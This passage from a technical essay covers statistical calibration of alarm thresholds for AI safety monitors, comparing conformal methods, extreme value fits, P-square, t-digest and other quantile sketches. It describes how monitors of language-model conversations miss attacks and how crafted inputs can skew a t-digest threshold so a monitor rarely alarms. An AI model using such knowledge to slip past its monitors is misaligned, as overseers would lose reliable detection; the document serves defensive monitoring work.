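Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn a calibration set into a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, whatever the distribution of the scores. Its basic version corrects a small bias in the plain quantile rule. With 1,000 benign scores and a target of 0.1%, the plain rule allows one score above the threshold, so it sets the threshold at the second-largest score. The true rate of that threshold averages 2/1001, or about 0.2%, which is twice the target. The conformal rule uses the r-th largest score, where r is the largest integer for which r/(m + 1) is at most α. In this example r = 1, so the threshold is the largest score and the true rate averages 1/1001, just below 0.1%.

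The guarantee needs only exchangeability, which means every ordering of the calibration scores and the new score is equally likely. But it holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and an operator has just one. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) gives an example with 30 calibration scores and an error target of 10%. The true error rate exceeds 15% for about 15% of calibration sets, and exceeds 20% for about 4%. The paper also shows that dependence among calibration scores changes the Beta distribution of error rates across calibration sets, while a change in later traffic shifts the error rate that a given threshold produces.

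*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration points as a rough guideline. At a 10% target, this typically gives a true rate between 8% and 12%, which is good enough for many purposes. At a 0.1% target, the same 1,000 points give a 95% range of 0.003% to 0.37%, so the guideline is of little use for an extreme threshold.

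Risk control extends the idea from coverage to other kinds of loss, and Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to live monitoring. A separate model rates the safety of a text as it grows, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the rating falls below a fixed threshold. Only the lowest rating in each text matters, so with the sign reversed this is the quantile of unit maxima again. They compare two ways to calibrate it on labelled safe texts:

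- Conformal risk control keeps the average false-alarm rate at or below the target. It requires (c + 1)/(m + 1) ≤ α, where c is the number of safe calibration texts that raise an alarm. For a 0.1% target, it needs at least 999 texts.
- The upper-confidence-bound method keeps the true rate below the target with a chosen probability, such as 95%. For a 0.1% target at that confidence, it needs at least 2,995 texts.

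The researchers tested both simple methods on mathematical solutions, single harmful exchanges and conversations in which people attacked a model. They compared these methods with e-valuators, which train a separate statistical model for each step of a text and accumulate evidence across steps. Both simple methods kept false alarms within their guarantees, while one version of the e-valuator exceeded the 5% and 10% targets on solutions by a Mistral model. On the mathematical solutions, the e-valuators caught more errors overall, but much later than the fixed thresholds, which raised their correct alarms after about half of the solution.

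The ratings mattered more than the calibration. The monitor caught nearly all harmful exchanges when the ratings came from a model fine-tuned to judge harm token by token, but less than 80% of successful attacks when they came from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. In a comparison on mathematics, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate model's ratings with the generating model's own token probabilities, which required no extra computation. At a false-alarm target near 30%, the share of errors caught fell from over 90% to about 50%. The targets ranged from 5% to 50%, so the results don't test calibration at 0.1%. The guarantees also require calibration texts that resemble later traffic. Online conformal methods, which update the threshold as scores arrive, relax this condition.

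### Extrapolating beyond the observed scores

A calibration set can be too small to estimate the threshold directly, for example when a new product has only 1,000 exchanges so far, or when an operator wants a threshold that only one benign session in a million crosses. Statisticians handle such cases with extreme value theory, fitting a curve to the highest scores and extending it past the data. They used the same theory to work out how high Dutch dikes should be after the 1953 flood.

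The usual method is called peaks over threshold. The operator picks a starting threshold u, high enough to be in the tail but low enough to leave plenty of scores above it. The excess of each such score s is y = s − u. A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan states that, for almost all common distributions, the excesses approach a single family of curves as u rises. This family is the generalised Pareto distribution:

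P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how far the excesses spread, and the shape ξ sets the kind of tail. A positive ξ means a heavy tail that shrinks like a power of y. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. A negative ξ means scores have an upper limit.

If N of the m scores exceed u, then N/m estimates the chance of exceeding u. Multiplying this by the formula above, setting the product equal to α and solving for the threshold t gives

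t = u + (σ/ξ) [(αm/N)^(−ξ) − 1]

or t = u + σ log(N/(αm)) when ξ = 0. Suppose 2% of benign logits exceed u = 2.0, the scale is 0.8, and the target is 0.1%. An exponential tail puts the threshold at 4.40. With ξ = 0.2 it would be 5.28, and with ξ = −0.2 it would be 3.80. An operator who assumes an exponential tail and uses 4.40 would get a false-alarm rate of 0.19% if the true shape is 0.2, and 0.02% if it is −0.2.

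The shape is hard to estimate. Near ξ = 0 its standard error is about 1/√N, or 0.22 for the 20 highest of 1,000 scores, so all three thresholds above are plausible with that much data. For an exponential tail, standard large-sample formulas give the resulting rate a relative error of about 3.5/√N. The plain order statistic, which uses only the rank of one score, has an error of about 4.5/√N at this depth, so it would need about 1.6 times as much data to match the fit. That is a modest gain for the extra assumption. The main reason to use the fit is that it gives a finite threshold even where the calibration set has no scores.

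A higher u makes the theorem's approximation more accurate but leaves fewer scores to fit. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between variance from too few excesses and bias from scores that don't belong to the tail. Gao prefers to abstain rather than extrapolate, which makes sense for anyone who wants a guarantee, since a fitted curve doesn't provide one.

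### SPOT and DSPOT

Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, turned peaks over threshold into a streaming algorithm called SPOT. It starts with a calibration batch of about 1,000 values. The program sets u at the 98% quantile of the batch, stores the roughly 20 excesses, fits ξ and σ, and calculates the alarm threshold t. It then handles each new value in one of three ways:

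- If the value is above t, the program raises an alarm and changes nothing else.
- If it is between u and t, the program stores its excess, adds one to both N and the total count, fits the curve again, and recalculates t.
- If it is at or below u, the program adds one to the total count.

Fitting means finding the ξ and σ that make the stored excesses most probable. Grimshaw's method reduces this search from two unknowns to one, the ratio ξ/σ. The equation for that ratio can have several solutions, so the program searches for all of them, adds the exponential case, and keeps the candidate that makes the excesses most probable.

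Leaving alarms out of the fit protects the threshold from attacks, but it also discards the highest benign scores. In an exponential tail with u at the 98th percentile and a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the discarded scores are 5% of the excesses, and removing them lowers the average excess by 16%. An exponential fit to the rest would lower the threshold enough to raise the false-alarm rate to about 0.17%. The lower threshold would then discard even more scores. This calculation assumes a long stream, and the effect would take time to build up.

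Siffer and colleagues first ran SPOT on 15,000 independent values from a normal distribution, with a target false-alarm rate of 0.1% and calibration batches of 300 to 5,000 values. Over 100 runs, the average error in the threshold fell as more values arrived and ended about equally low for every batch size. However, they measured the error in the threshold rather than in the false-alarm rate. The correct threshold is 3.09. A threshold 5% too low gives a false-alarm rate of 0.17%, and one 5% too high gives 0.06%.

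They then used SPOT to look for network scans in recorded internet traffic. It tracked the share of connection-opening packets in 50-millisecond windows, with a target alarm rate of one window in 10,000. Flagging every connection in the windows that raised an alarm caught 86% of the malicious connections, with a false-positive rate of just under 4%. The two rates are not comparable because the target applied to windows and the false-positive rate to connections.

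SPOT assumes that the distribution never changes. DSPOT, for "drift SPOT", relaxes this by subtracting a moving average from each value:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ − (average of the last d values that raised no alarm)

The program then runs SPOT on the differences. When a difference raises an alarm, the program leaves the average unchanged. On the day of an explosion at a French nuclear plant in 2017, DSPOT flagged the fall in the operator's share price at around 11:00, when the incident became official. On satellite measurements of a magnetic field, the threshold followed the signal at first but stayed too high after about 9,000 minutes, because the program kept the large earlier peaks. The researchers suggest keeping only the most recent peaks.

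For an activation monitor, the moving average would correct a change that raises all scores equally, such as a new constant in the probe, but it would do little to correct for a change in the mix of traffic. If security exchanges grow from 1% to 2% of traffic and score 8 logits above the rest, the average rises by only 0.08 logits, while the number of these high-scoring exchanges doubles.

Speed is unlikely to be a problem for exchange scores. The Python implementation took about 0.35 milliseconds per value on a laptop and stored about 2% of the values. At that speed, one processor core could easily handle the hypothetical deployment's 23 exchanges a second, but its 23,000 token scores a second would need about eight cores.

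### Logits, probabilities and mixed tails

Converting logits to probabilities doesn't change the Beta distribution, apart from the ties that rounding creates, but it does affect a fitted curve. Near 1, the distance between a probability and 1 is about e^(−s), where s is the logit. An exponential tail of logits with scale σ therefore becomes a bounded tail of probabilities with shape ξ = −σ. Peaks over threshold covers this case in theory, but the approximation e^(−s) is good only for logits above about 2, and the fit is fragile in practice. If σ is above 1, the probabilities pile up against 1 and the maximum-likelihood fit breaks down. The fitted threshold can also come out above 1, and then the monitor never raises an alarm. Fitting the curve to logits avoids these problems.

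Mixed traffic causes a more serious problem. Suppose 2% of ordinary exchanges score above 2.0, and the amounts by which they exceed it follow an exponential distribution with scale 0.5. Another 0.2% of all traffic is legitimate security work, whose scores are normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. A calibration set of 1,000 exchanges contains two from security work on average, but 14% of such sets contain none. For a 0.1% target, an exponential fit to one of those sets gives a threshold of about 3.5. The true false-alarm rate is then 0.29%, because nearly all the security work scores above the threshold, even though the fit to the ordinary exchanges may look perfect. When the set does contain a few security exchanges, one curve has to describe two different tails, and the result depends heavily on how many of those exchanges there are.

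The Iris results suggest that real tails are mixed in this way. Between the 5% and the 1% setting, the share of benign sessions flagged fell from 2.48% to 0.21% in the synthetic data, a factor of 12, but only from 9.64% to 3.61% in data from the vendor Handshake, a factor of 2.7. The Handshake figure at the stricter setting is based on about six sessions, so the difference is uncertain. If the difference is real, Handshake sessions make up a growing share of the tail as the threshold rises, and a curve fitted at the 5% level would set a 0.1% threshold too low.

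Siffer and colleagues restrict their method to data whose distribution has a single peak, which excludes the clearest mixtures. An operator can also check the fit by repeating it with u at the 95%, 98% and 99% quantiles. If the alarm threshold keeps rising or keeps falling as u increases, the tail probably contains several kinds of traffic, and each kind with enough scores to fit should have its own curve. The check can't detect a kind of traffic that is missing from the calibration set.

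## The P-square algorithm: five markers per threshold

The P-square algorithm needs only five points on the curve of the whole distribution, however long the stream runs, whereas SPOT has to store the roughly 2% of scores above its starting threshold. Jain and Chlamtac (1985), in *The P² Algorithm for Dynamic Calculation of Quantiles and Histograms*, designed it for simulation programs that could not hold all their results in memory, and suggested building it into a "quantile chip" for industrial controllers. The name is short for piecewise-parabolic, after the formula that moves the points. The two methods can also work together. A Rust implementation of SPOT, docs.rs' *libspot-rs 0.3.0*, contains a P-square estimator, presumably to find the starting threshold.

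### How the markers move

Jain and Chlamtac call the five points markers. Marker i has a height qᵢ, which is a score, and a position nᵢ, which is the estimated number of scores at or below that height. To estimate the p quantile after n scores, the program tries to keep the markers at these positions:

| Marker | Quantile it follows | For a 0.1% target | Desired position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | minimum | 0 | 1 |
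| 2 | p/2 | 0.4995 | (n − 1)p/2 + 1 |
| 3 | p | 0.999 | (n − 1)p + 1 |
| 4 | (1 + p)/2 | 0.9995 | (n − 1)(1 + p)/2 + 1 |
| 5 | maximum | 1 | n |

The height of marker 3 is the alarm threshold. To begin, the program sorts the first five scores, uses them as the five heights, and numbers the positions 1 to 5. It then handles each new score x in four steps:

1. If x is a new minimum or maximum, it becomes the height of marker 1 or marker 5.
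2. Every marker higher than x moves up one position, since one more score now lies below it. Marker 1 always stays at position 1, and marker 5 is always at n.
3. The program recalculates the desired positions.
4. It checks markers 2, 3 and 4 in turn. If a marker is at least one position away from where it should be, and the next position in that direction is free, the marker moves there and gets a new height.

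The new height comes from a parabola through the marker and its two neighbours. With d = +1 for a move up and −1 for a move down,

q′ᵢ = qᵢ + d/(nᵢ₊₁ − nᵢ₋₁) × [(nᵢ − nᵢ₋₁ + d)(qᵢ₊₁ − qᵢ)/(nᵢ₊₁ − nᵢ) + (nᵢ₊₁ − nᵢ − d)(qᵢ − qᵢ₋₁)/(nᵢ − nᵢ₋₁)]

This is less forbidding than it looks. The slopes of the straight lines to the upper and lower neighbours are (qᵢ₊₁ − qᵢ)/(nᵢ₊₁ − nᵢ) and (qᵢ − qᵢ₋₁)/(nᵢ − nᵢ₋₁), and the marker moves by a weighted average of the two. If the result does not lie between the neighbours' heights, the program uses a straight line instead:

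q′ᵢ = qᵢ + d(Q − qᵢ)/(N − nᵢ)

where Q and N are the height and position of the neighbour in the direction of the move.

### A worked example

Jain and Chlamtac's own example estimates a median, so p = 0.5. The values come from an exponential distribution with a true median of 6.93, and the first seven are 0.02, 0.15, 0.74, 3.39, 0.83, 22.37 and 10.15. Sorting the first five gives heights of 0.02, 0.15, 0.74, 0.83 and 3.39. The sixth value is a new maximum, so marker 5 rises to 22.37 and position 6, and no other marker is far enough from its desired position to move. The seventh value falls between markers 4 and 5, which leaves this state:

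| | Marker 1 | Marker 2 | Marker 3 | Marker 4 | Marker 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 22.37 |
| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Desired position | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 7 |

Marker 3 should move to position 4, but marker 4 is still there. Marker 4 is 1.5 positions too low and has room above it, so it moves to position 5. Its new height is

0.83 + 1/(7 − 3) × [2 × (22.37 − 0.83)/3 + 2 × (0.83 − 0.74)/1] = 4.47

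The eighth value, 15.43, also falls above marker 4. Marker 3 now has room to move, and the median estimate rises from 0.74 to 2.18. After all 20 values, the estimate is 4.44, which is closer to the true median than the sample median of 2.43, but only by luck.

The estimate depends on the order of the data. After the first seven values it is 0.74, but if the same seven arrive in reverse order it is 1.98. Their actual median is 0.83. The reversed run also needs the straight-line formula, because the parabola would put marker 2 at −0.59, below the smallest value. The effect of order shrinks on a long stream of independent scores. It matters more when the order has a pattern, for example when traffic comes from office workers in the morning and hobbyists in the evening.

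### What changes at the 99.9% quantile

With p = 0.999, the threshold is too low at first. It starts as the median of five scores, so about half of all benign exchanges would raise an alarm. Marker 3 then moves up at most one position per score and can never pass position n − 2, because markers 4 and 5 occupy the positions above it. Its desired position is above n − 2 until 2,001 scores have arrived. After 500 scores, even if marker 3's height exactly matched the score at its position, the threshold would be no higher than the third-highest score, which has an average false-alarm rate of 0.6%, six times the target.

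The hypothetical deployment processes 2,001 exchanges in about a minute and a half, but a stream with 1,000 exchanges a day takes two days. The easy remedy is to store the first 20,000 scores or so, sort them, and set all five markers from the sorted list. For small streams, storing only the highest scores may be better than using P-square. A month of 1,000 exchanges a day has 30 exceedances at a 0.1% target, so a list of the 31 highest scores gives the exact threshold. A typical implementation of P-square stores 20 numbers, so it saves little memory.

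Once the stream is long, the markers around the threshold are very unevenly spaced. Almost half of all scores lie between markers 2 and 3, but only 0.05% lie between markers 3 and 4. The parabolic formula gives the slope to marker 4 a weight of 0.999 and the slope to marker 2 a weight of 0.001, so the size of each step depends almost entirely on the narrow interval above the threshold. If the tail is exponential, the steps are about 39% too large, because scores thin out between the 99.9% and 99.95% quantiles.

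Steps of the wrong size make the threshold noisier or slower to settle, but with steady traffic and enough exceedances they shouldn't bias it much. On average, marker 3 moves up one position for each score above it and down one for every thousand scores below it. These moves cancel out when one score in a thousand lies above the marker, whatever the step size.

An extreme score can still distort the estimate early in the stream. Suppose the stream has 10,000 scores, so that about five lie above marker 4, and a new score exceeds the old maximum by 10 logits. The jump adds roughly 0.9 logits to the next upward step of marker 4, and through it about 0.2 logits to the next step of marker 3. After 2 million scores, the same jump would add only about 0.005 logits to marker 4. Jain and Chlamtac call markers 2 and 4 "outlier guards" because these markers reduce the effect of extreme scores on the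 estimate. Their three-marker version, in which the maximum acts directly on the estimate, had much larger errors.

Jain and Chlamtac advise against using the algorithm when the distribution has a discontinuity close to the quantile. For an alarm threshold, an empty gap between ordinary traffic and a cluster of high-scoring security work is fairly harmless, since every threshold inside the gap gives the same false-alarm rate. A large group of tied scores is worse, because a tiny error in the threshold can change whether all of them trigger the alarm. If there are only a few possible scores, Jain and Chlamtac suggest keeping a count for each value instead. For Kimi K3's whole-number scores, 101 counters would give the exact quantile.

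The P-square estimate has no proven error bound. The documentation of a Rust library, docs.rs' *average 0.9.3*, states this and recommends methods with bounded error for small samples. A later version, docs.rs' *average 0.16.0*, extends the advice to discrete distributions and to quantiles near a singularity. Any method that reads a stream once with fixed memory must make errors on some streams, but several quantile sketches have proven error bounds.

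### Measured accuracy

In the original tests, Jain and Chlamtac used four distributions (exponential, normal, log-normal and uniform), with 50 random samples for each curve. They compared the mean squared error of P-square with that of sorting all the data. The two errors were comparable and shrank towards zero as the samples grew, for the median and for the 10%, 90%, 95% and 99% quantiles. A mean squared error estimated from 50 samples is uncertain by about 20%, so a modest loss of accuracy would not have shown. They also found that the inner markers worked best halfway between the quantile and the extremes, but their example is again the median, where that placement is much more natural than at 99.9%.

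Later results are worse. Arandjelović, Pham and Venkatesh (2014), in *Two Maximum Entropy Based Algorithms for Running Quantile Estimation*, ran P-square on a million independent values from a normal distribution. It was clearly the least accurate of the methods they compared at the 95%, 99% and 99.5% quantiles, though the others used 100 or 500 stored values or bins. It did extremely well on a second artificial stream, in which a coin flip decided which of two normal distributions each value came from. The coin's odds never changed, so this was also a test on steady data, although the paper describes the stream as non-stationary.

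They then used motion statistics from three surveillance cameras. On the longest stream, with 10.4 million values, P-square estimated the 99% quantile with a mean relative error of 45.6%. The error was 17.5% for a random sample of 500 values and 0.9% for a histogram with 500 equal bins. The researchers' own histogram, which places its bin edges at observed values, had an error of 0.5% with only 12 bins. On another stream, P-square estimated the 95% quantile well at first but could not follow it when it fell.

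These comparisons measured P-square against the quantile of all data seen so far, so they did not penalise it for retaining old data. The markers still lagged behind that quantile. However, the 45.6% is an error in the quantile's value and is a poor guide to the resulting false-alarm rate. The camera statistics also have extreme bursts (on this stream the standard deviation is seven times the mean), and there is no particular reason to expect the same of logits.

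*The Adaptable Buffer Algorithm for High Quantile Estimation in Non-Stationary Data Streams* (Arandjelović, Pham and Venkatesh, 2015) reports relative errors of 15.7%, 3.1% and 84.2% for P-square at the 95% quantile of the three camera streams. For quantiles between 99% and 99.95%, it compares only the two best methods, which do not include P-square. Neither paper therefore reports P-square's error at 99.9%, the quantile an alarm threshold needs.

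The statistics package SAS offers P-square with more than five markers. By default, SAS's *MEANS Procedure* uses 7 for the median and 105 for the 99% quantile. Even with these, SAS cautions that reliable estimates at 95% and 99% may be impossible for some data. SAS's 1999 manual page *The MEANS Procedure* attributes this caution to simulation studies and gives heavy-tailed and skewed distributions as examples. Another SAS routine lets a marker move several positions at once. SAS's *The STDIZE Procedure* advises that this routine often needs 10,000 values or more for quantiles at or beyond 90%. A sample of 10,000 has 1,000 values above the 90% quantile. Getting 1,000 above the 99.9% quantile takes a million values, or half a day of the hypothetical deployment.

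### Tracking several quantiles

An operator who wants several thresholds on the same score can run a separate set of five markers for each, or share markers between them. The C++ library Boost includes a shared version, *extended p square*, based on work by Kimmo Raatikainen. For m quantiles, it keeps m + 2 principal markers, at the quantiles and the two extremes, and m + 1 middle markers between them. The total is 2m + 3, or five for a single quantile. Gemini's two-threshold cascade would need seven markers instead of ten. Boost also has a variant for weighted samples, *weighted extended p square*. *Estimating percentiles in stochastic simulation* (Raatikainen, 1992) also addresses dependent sequences and how long a simulation has to run.

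It can also be worth tracking extra quantiles just to improve the estimate of the one used as the threshold. Following the 99.8% quantile alongside the 99.9% adds two markers, including a middle marker at 99.85%, so the threshold has a nearby marker on both sides. For an exponential tail, the steps are then about 10% too large instead of 39%.

Jain and Chlamtac also proposed a version that builds a full histogram from evenly spaced markers. It suits a wide range of quantiles but is inefficient in the tail. With 105 markers, each cell holds almost 1% of the scores, so the 99.9% quantile falls between the second-highest marker and the maximum. Placing a marker exactly at that quantile would take 1,001 evenly spaced markers.

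### Separate servers and old traffic

Markers from different servers cannot be merged exactly. Suppose two servers handle equal amounts of traffic, their tails are exponential with a scale of 0.8 logits, and their 99.9% quantiles are 3.0 and 6.0. The correct common threshold is 5.46. Averaging the two quantiles gives 4.5, which would produce an overall false-alarm rate of 0.33%. No formula can recover the correct threshold from the markers alone, because 5.46 lies between markers 2 and 3 on the second server, which shows only that between 0.1% and 50% of that server's scores are higher. For exchange scores, the servers can send every score to one central estimator.

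The positions also count every score since the start. *Joint Tracking of Multiple Quantiles Through Conditional Quantiles* (2019) points out that stale data therefore affect the markers and that the method does not handle changing streams. The step size is inversely proportional to the length of the stream. After 30 days, or 60 million exchanges, one step at the 99.9% quantile of the same exponential tail is about 0.00002 logits. If a model update then raises all benign scores by 0.5 logits, the false-alarm rate jumps from 0.1% to 0.19%. A day later, the threshold has risen by only 0.03 logits and the rate is still about 0.18%. Sorting the whole history would adapt no faster, but it would be easy to sort only the recent scores. P-square cannot remove old scores from its counts, so the operator has to restart the algorithm and go through the slow beginning again.

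## The t-digest and other quantile sketches

A t-digest stores dozens or hundreds of points where P-square stores five, and it packs them most densely near the two ends of the distribution. Digests from different servers can be combined, which P-square's markers don't allow. Dunning and Ertl (2019), in *Computing Extremely Accurate Quantiles Using t-Digests*, mention that Netflix and Microsoft use t-digests for internal monitoring and that the search engine Elasticsearch includes them. An operator who requests a 99.9% quantile from a metrics system may well get a t-digest estimate without having chosen the method. The estimate is usually good, but nobody has proved a limit on its error. Several other sketches have a proven limit, though sometimes on a quantity that is of little use for judging the false-alarm rate.

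### Clusters and the arcsine scale function

The t-digest groups neighbouring scores into clusters and stores each cluster's mean and count, which Dunning and Ertl call its centroid and weight. When a cluster of 40 scores with a mean of 3.20 takes in a new score of 3.61, the weight rises to 41 and the mean to 3.21, and the algorithm discards the score itself.

Large clusters save memory but blur the distribution, so the t-digest allows them in the middle and keeps them small at the ends. A scale function sets the limit. A common choice uses the arcsine:

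k(q) = (c/2π) · arcsin(2q − 1)

Here q is the share of scores below a point, and c is the compression, the setting that controls the size of the digest. A cluster that stretches from share q₁ to share q₂ must satisfy

k(q₂) − k(q₁) ≤ 1

unless it contains only one score. The curve is steep near 0 and 1, so one unit of k covers a much smaller share of the scores there than in the middle. Because k rises by c/2 from one end to the other, a digest with compression 100 has about 50 full clusters.

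Very few of them are left for an alarm threshold. Between q = 0.999 and q = 1, k rises by

(c/2π) · arccos(0.998) ≈ 0.0101 c

which is about 1 at compression 100 and about 10 at compression 1,000. With the lower setting, the whole top 0.1% of the data spans only about one cluster. In the hypothetical deployment of 2 million exchanges a day, the highest cluster could hold 1,973 scores and the next one 5,912, and the threshold for a 0.1% target would fall almost exactly on the boundary between them. With compression 1,000, the top 0.1% spans about ten clusters, and those near the threshold hold about 400 scores each.

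### Buffering, merging and overlap

Scores don't arrive in order, so the program has to form its clusters gradually. The usual version works in batches:

1. It collects new scores in a buffer, typically ten times as long as the compression.
2. When the buffer is full, it sorts the new scores together with the existing centroids, and treats each new score as a cluster of weight 1.
3. It goes through the sorted list once. As long as the current cluster stays within its limit, the program adds the next item to it. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
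4. It empties the buffer.

The clusters would cover separate ranges if all the data arrived sorted, but with ordinary data they overlap. A cluster with a mean of 3.2 may contain scores of 3.5, while its neighbour with a mean of 3.4 contains scores of 3.1, so the two means are no longer enough to tell how many scores lie below 3.3. Dunning and Ertl found that, with compression 100 and every merging pass running upwards, clusters commonly overlapped with the next three or four, which made the digest substantially less accurate. It helps to alternate the direction of the passes, and to work with about three times the final compression and then reduce the digest in a last pass. With both remedies, on a million values, only adjacent clusters overlapped, though the digest needed about 20% more merging passes.

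### Reading the threshold

To read the 99.9% quantile, the program adds up the cluster weights until it reaches 99.9% of the total, then interpolates between neighboring means. It assumes that half of each cluster's scores lie on each side of its mean and that the scores between two means are evenly spread. A cluster with a single score needs no such assumption, because its mean is that score.

Assuming that values are spread evenly between cluster means biases the t-digest's estimates in the tail. Suppose that benign logits have an exponential tail with a scale of 0.8, and that the clusters don't overlap and are as full as the arcsine function allows. At compression 100, the mean of the highest cluster is 0.81 logits above the true threshold and the mean of the next cluster is 0.67 below it. Interpolating between them gives a threshold 0.43 logits too high, so the false-alarm rate is 0.058%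 instead of the requested 0.1%. At compression 1,000, the threshold error is about 0.005 logits and the false-alarm rate is 0.099%. These values are calculated for an idealised digest; the error in a real one depends on how full its clusters are and how much they overlap.

A single faulty score can also distort an average. If a numerical fault produces one score of 10,000, it raises the mean of the 1,973 scores in the highest cluster by 5 logits and the interpolated threshold by almost 4, so the monitor would hardly ever raise an alarm. If the threshold were instead found by sorting all the scores, it would barely move, because the faulty score would just be the highest in the list.

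### Logarithmic scale functions

Dunning and Ertl also give scale functions that shrink the end clusters much further. One is

k(q) = c/(4 ln(n/c) + 24) · ln(q/(1 − q))

where n is the number of scores so far. Near either end, the arcsine function limits a cluster to a size proportional to √(q(1 − q)), and this one to a size proportional to q(1 − q). (A close variant uses the smaller of q and 1 − q.) The first and last clusters always contain a single score.

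With compression 100 and 2 million scores, each cluster can extend about 1.9 times as many ranks down from the maximum as the cluster above it. From the top, the clusters can hold 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15 scores, and so on, so the 2,000th-highest score falls in the fourteenth cluster. The same idealised calculation gives a false-alarm rate between 0.094% and 0.098%, depending on where the boundaries fall. A faulty score of 10,000 would do no harm, because it would occupy the top cluster alone.

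Dunning and Ertl tested the three functions on a million values from a uniform distribution, with 50 repetitions and compression 100. At the 99.9% quantile and beyond, the two logarithmic functions had errors below 10 parts per million with only 50 to 60 clusters. For a false-alarm target of 0.1%, or 1,000 parts per million, errors that small would keep the rate within 1% of the target. The arcsine function's relative error began to rise steeply at the 99.9% quantile and had exceeded the range of their chart by a target of 0.001%.

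A uniform distribution suits a method that assumes an even spread between centroids, though. For the exponential tail above, the calculated error of the logarithmic function is 20 to 60 parts per million, which is still small enough for most operators. As Dunning and Ertl raised the compression, the error fell with its inverse square at low settings but only with its inverse square root at high ones. They had no rigorous explanation for this.

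The digest in these tests took less than 800 bytes. The arcsine version with compression 1,000 needs about 6 kB, slightly less than the exact list of the day's 2,001 highest scores. Unlike the list, a digest works without an estimate of the day's volume and can also give other quantiles.

### Inputs that defeat the t-digest

The t-digest's weak point is the overlap between clusters, which an attacker who knows the algorithm can make as bad as they like. For example, a cluster with one score of −9.9 and 99 scores of 0.1 has a mean of 0. If new scores then arrive between 0 and 0.1, the digest places them above the whole cluster, although 99 of its 100 scores are higher. The attacker can build a second lopsided cluster in the gap between 0 and 0.1, then a third in the gap the second one creates, and the errors add up.

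*Theory meets Practice at the Median* (Cormode, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) shows how large the error can get. The rank error can approach 100% of the data with either equal-sized clusters or one of the logarithmic functions, and it can get arbitrarily close to 50% or more with the function given above. A higher compression makes the eventual error larger. In practice, the gaps shrink so quickly that ordinary floating-point numbers run out of precision after a few rounds. The researchers therefore targeted values around zero, where floating-point numbers are most closely spaced, and produced large errors with equal-sized clusters and compression 500. With the logarithmic functions, the version they ran did not push the error into the tails. They thought doing so would require higher-precision arithmetic.

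The t-digest can make large errors even without an attacker if the data are strange enough. In one experiment, researchers drew about a million independent values whose magnitudes ranged from 10⁻³⁰² to 10³⁰², half of them negative, and repeated this 4,096 times. They compared the t-digest with ReqSketch, a sketch with a proven limit on its error. Both took up about 2.6 kB, and the t-digest used a logarithmic scale function that concentrates on the upper end. At the 80% quantile, the t-digest's typical error approached 30 percentage points, while reporting the maximum of the whole stream would have been wrong by only 20. ReqSketch's error was close to zero at the upper end. In one run, two neighbouring t-digest centroids lay at about −10⁻³⁰² and 10⁻¹⁰¹, with roughly 40% of all values between them.

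Logits look nothing like the inputs on which the t-digest does badly. Their magnitudes, between 0.001 and 20, span a little over four powers of ten, and Cormode and colleagues found the t-digest clearly preferable when magnitudes stayed between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10¹⁰. They acknowledge that the bad inputs are "far from appearing natural" and that ReqSketch is appreciably less accurate on ordinary data. (Two of the four had helped to invent ReqSketch, and the other two worked at Splunk, which had deployed the t-digest.) Their charts use 200 evenly spaced ranks, so the results show little about the 99.9% quantile. People who want a monitor's threshold to be wrong are a greater practical concern than unusual distributions, because they can choose what they send.

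### What a guarantee has to limit

An error limit is useful here only if it keeps the false-alarm rate near the target. Sketches with proven limits limit different kinds of error, so the same "1% error" can be excellent or worthless depending on which kind is limited. The table assumes a target false-alarm rate of 0.1% and leaves out sampling variation.

| Sketch and setting | What the limit applies to | False-alarm rate it allows |
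|---|---|---|
| Greenwald–Khanna or KLL, error 0.1% | Rank, as a share of all scores | 0 to 0.2% |
| ReqSketch, error 5% | Rank, as a share of the scores above the threshold | 0.095% to 0.105% |
| DDSketch on logits, error 1% | Value of the threshold | 0.094% to 0.106% for a threshold of 6 |
| DDSketch on probabilities, error 1% | Value of the threshold | 0 to 0.51% for the same threshold |

The DDSketch rows also assume that the tail thins by a factor of e per logit. KLL and ReqSketch make random choices, so their limits hold with a probability that the operator sets, such as 99%.

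### Additive rank error: Greenwald–Khanna and KLL

Most of the theory concerns additive error. After n scores have arrived, the estimated number of scores below any point may be wrong by at most εn. With ε = 0.1%, the error may be as large as the target itself. In the hypothetical deployment, the operator could get anywhere from zero to 4,000 false alarms a day with the sketch still within its error bound. To hold the rate within 10% of the target, ε has to be 0.01%.

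The Greenwald–Khanna summary is a sorted list of selected scores, each with limits on its possible rank. Chen and Zhang (2020) explain in *A Survey of Approximate Quantile Computation on Large-scale Data (Technical Report)* that the program stores two counts with each score. The first is the difference between the score's lowest possible rank and that of the previous score on the list. The second is the difference between the score's own highest and lowest possible ranks. The sum of the two counts must not exceed 2εn. This limit grows as the stream gets longer, so the program can keep deleting scores from the list, adding each deleted score's first count to that of the next score. To answer a query, it picks a listed score whose possible ranks all lie within εn of the requested rank.

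The method makes no random choices, and its limit holds on every stream. But the list can be long, with a proven maximum of 11/(2ε) · log(2εn) entries, or several hundred thousand for ε = 0.01% and 2 million scores. Each entry has three numbers, so in the worst case the operator saves little memory compared with storing all the scores.

*Optimal Quantile Approximation in Streams* (Karnin, Lang and Liberty, 2016) introduces the KLL sketch, which needs much less memory. It stores scores in buffers called compactors. When a compactor is full, the program sorts its scores, keeps either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered ones by coin toss, and doubles the weight of each score it keeps. Suppose a compactor holds the six scores −4.1, −3.0, −2.2, 0.5, 1.9 and 3.3. Four of them are below 1, and the estimate after compaction is four whichever half is kept. Three are below 0, and the estimate becomes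 either four or two with equal probability. One compaction therefore changes any estimated rank by at most the original weight of a single score, and the errors from many compactions tend to cancel.

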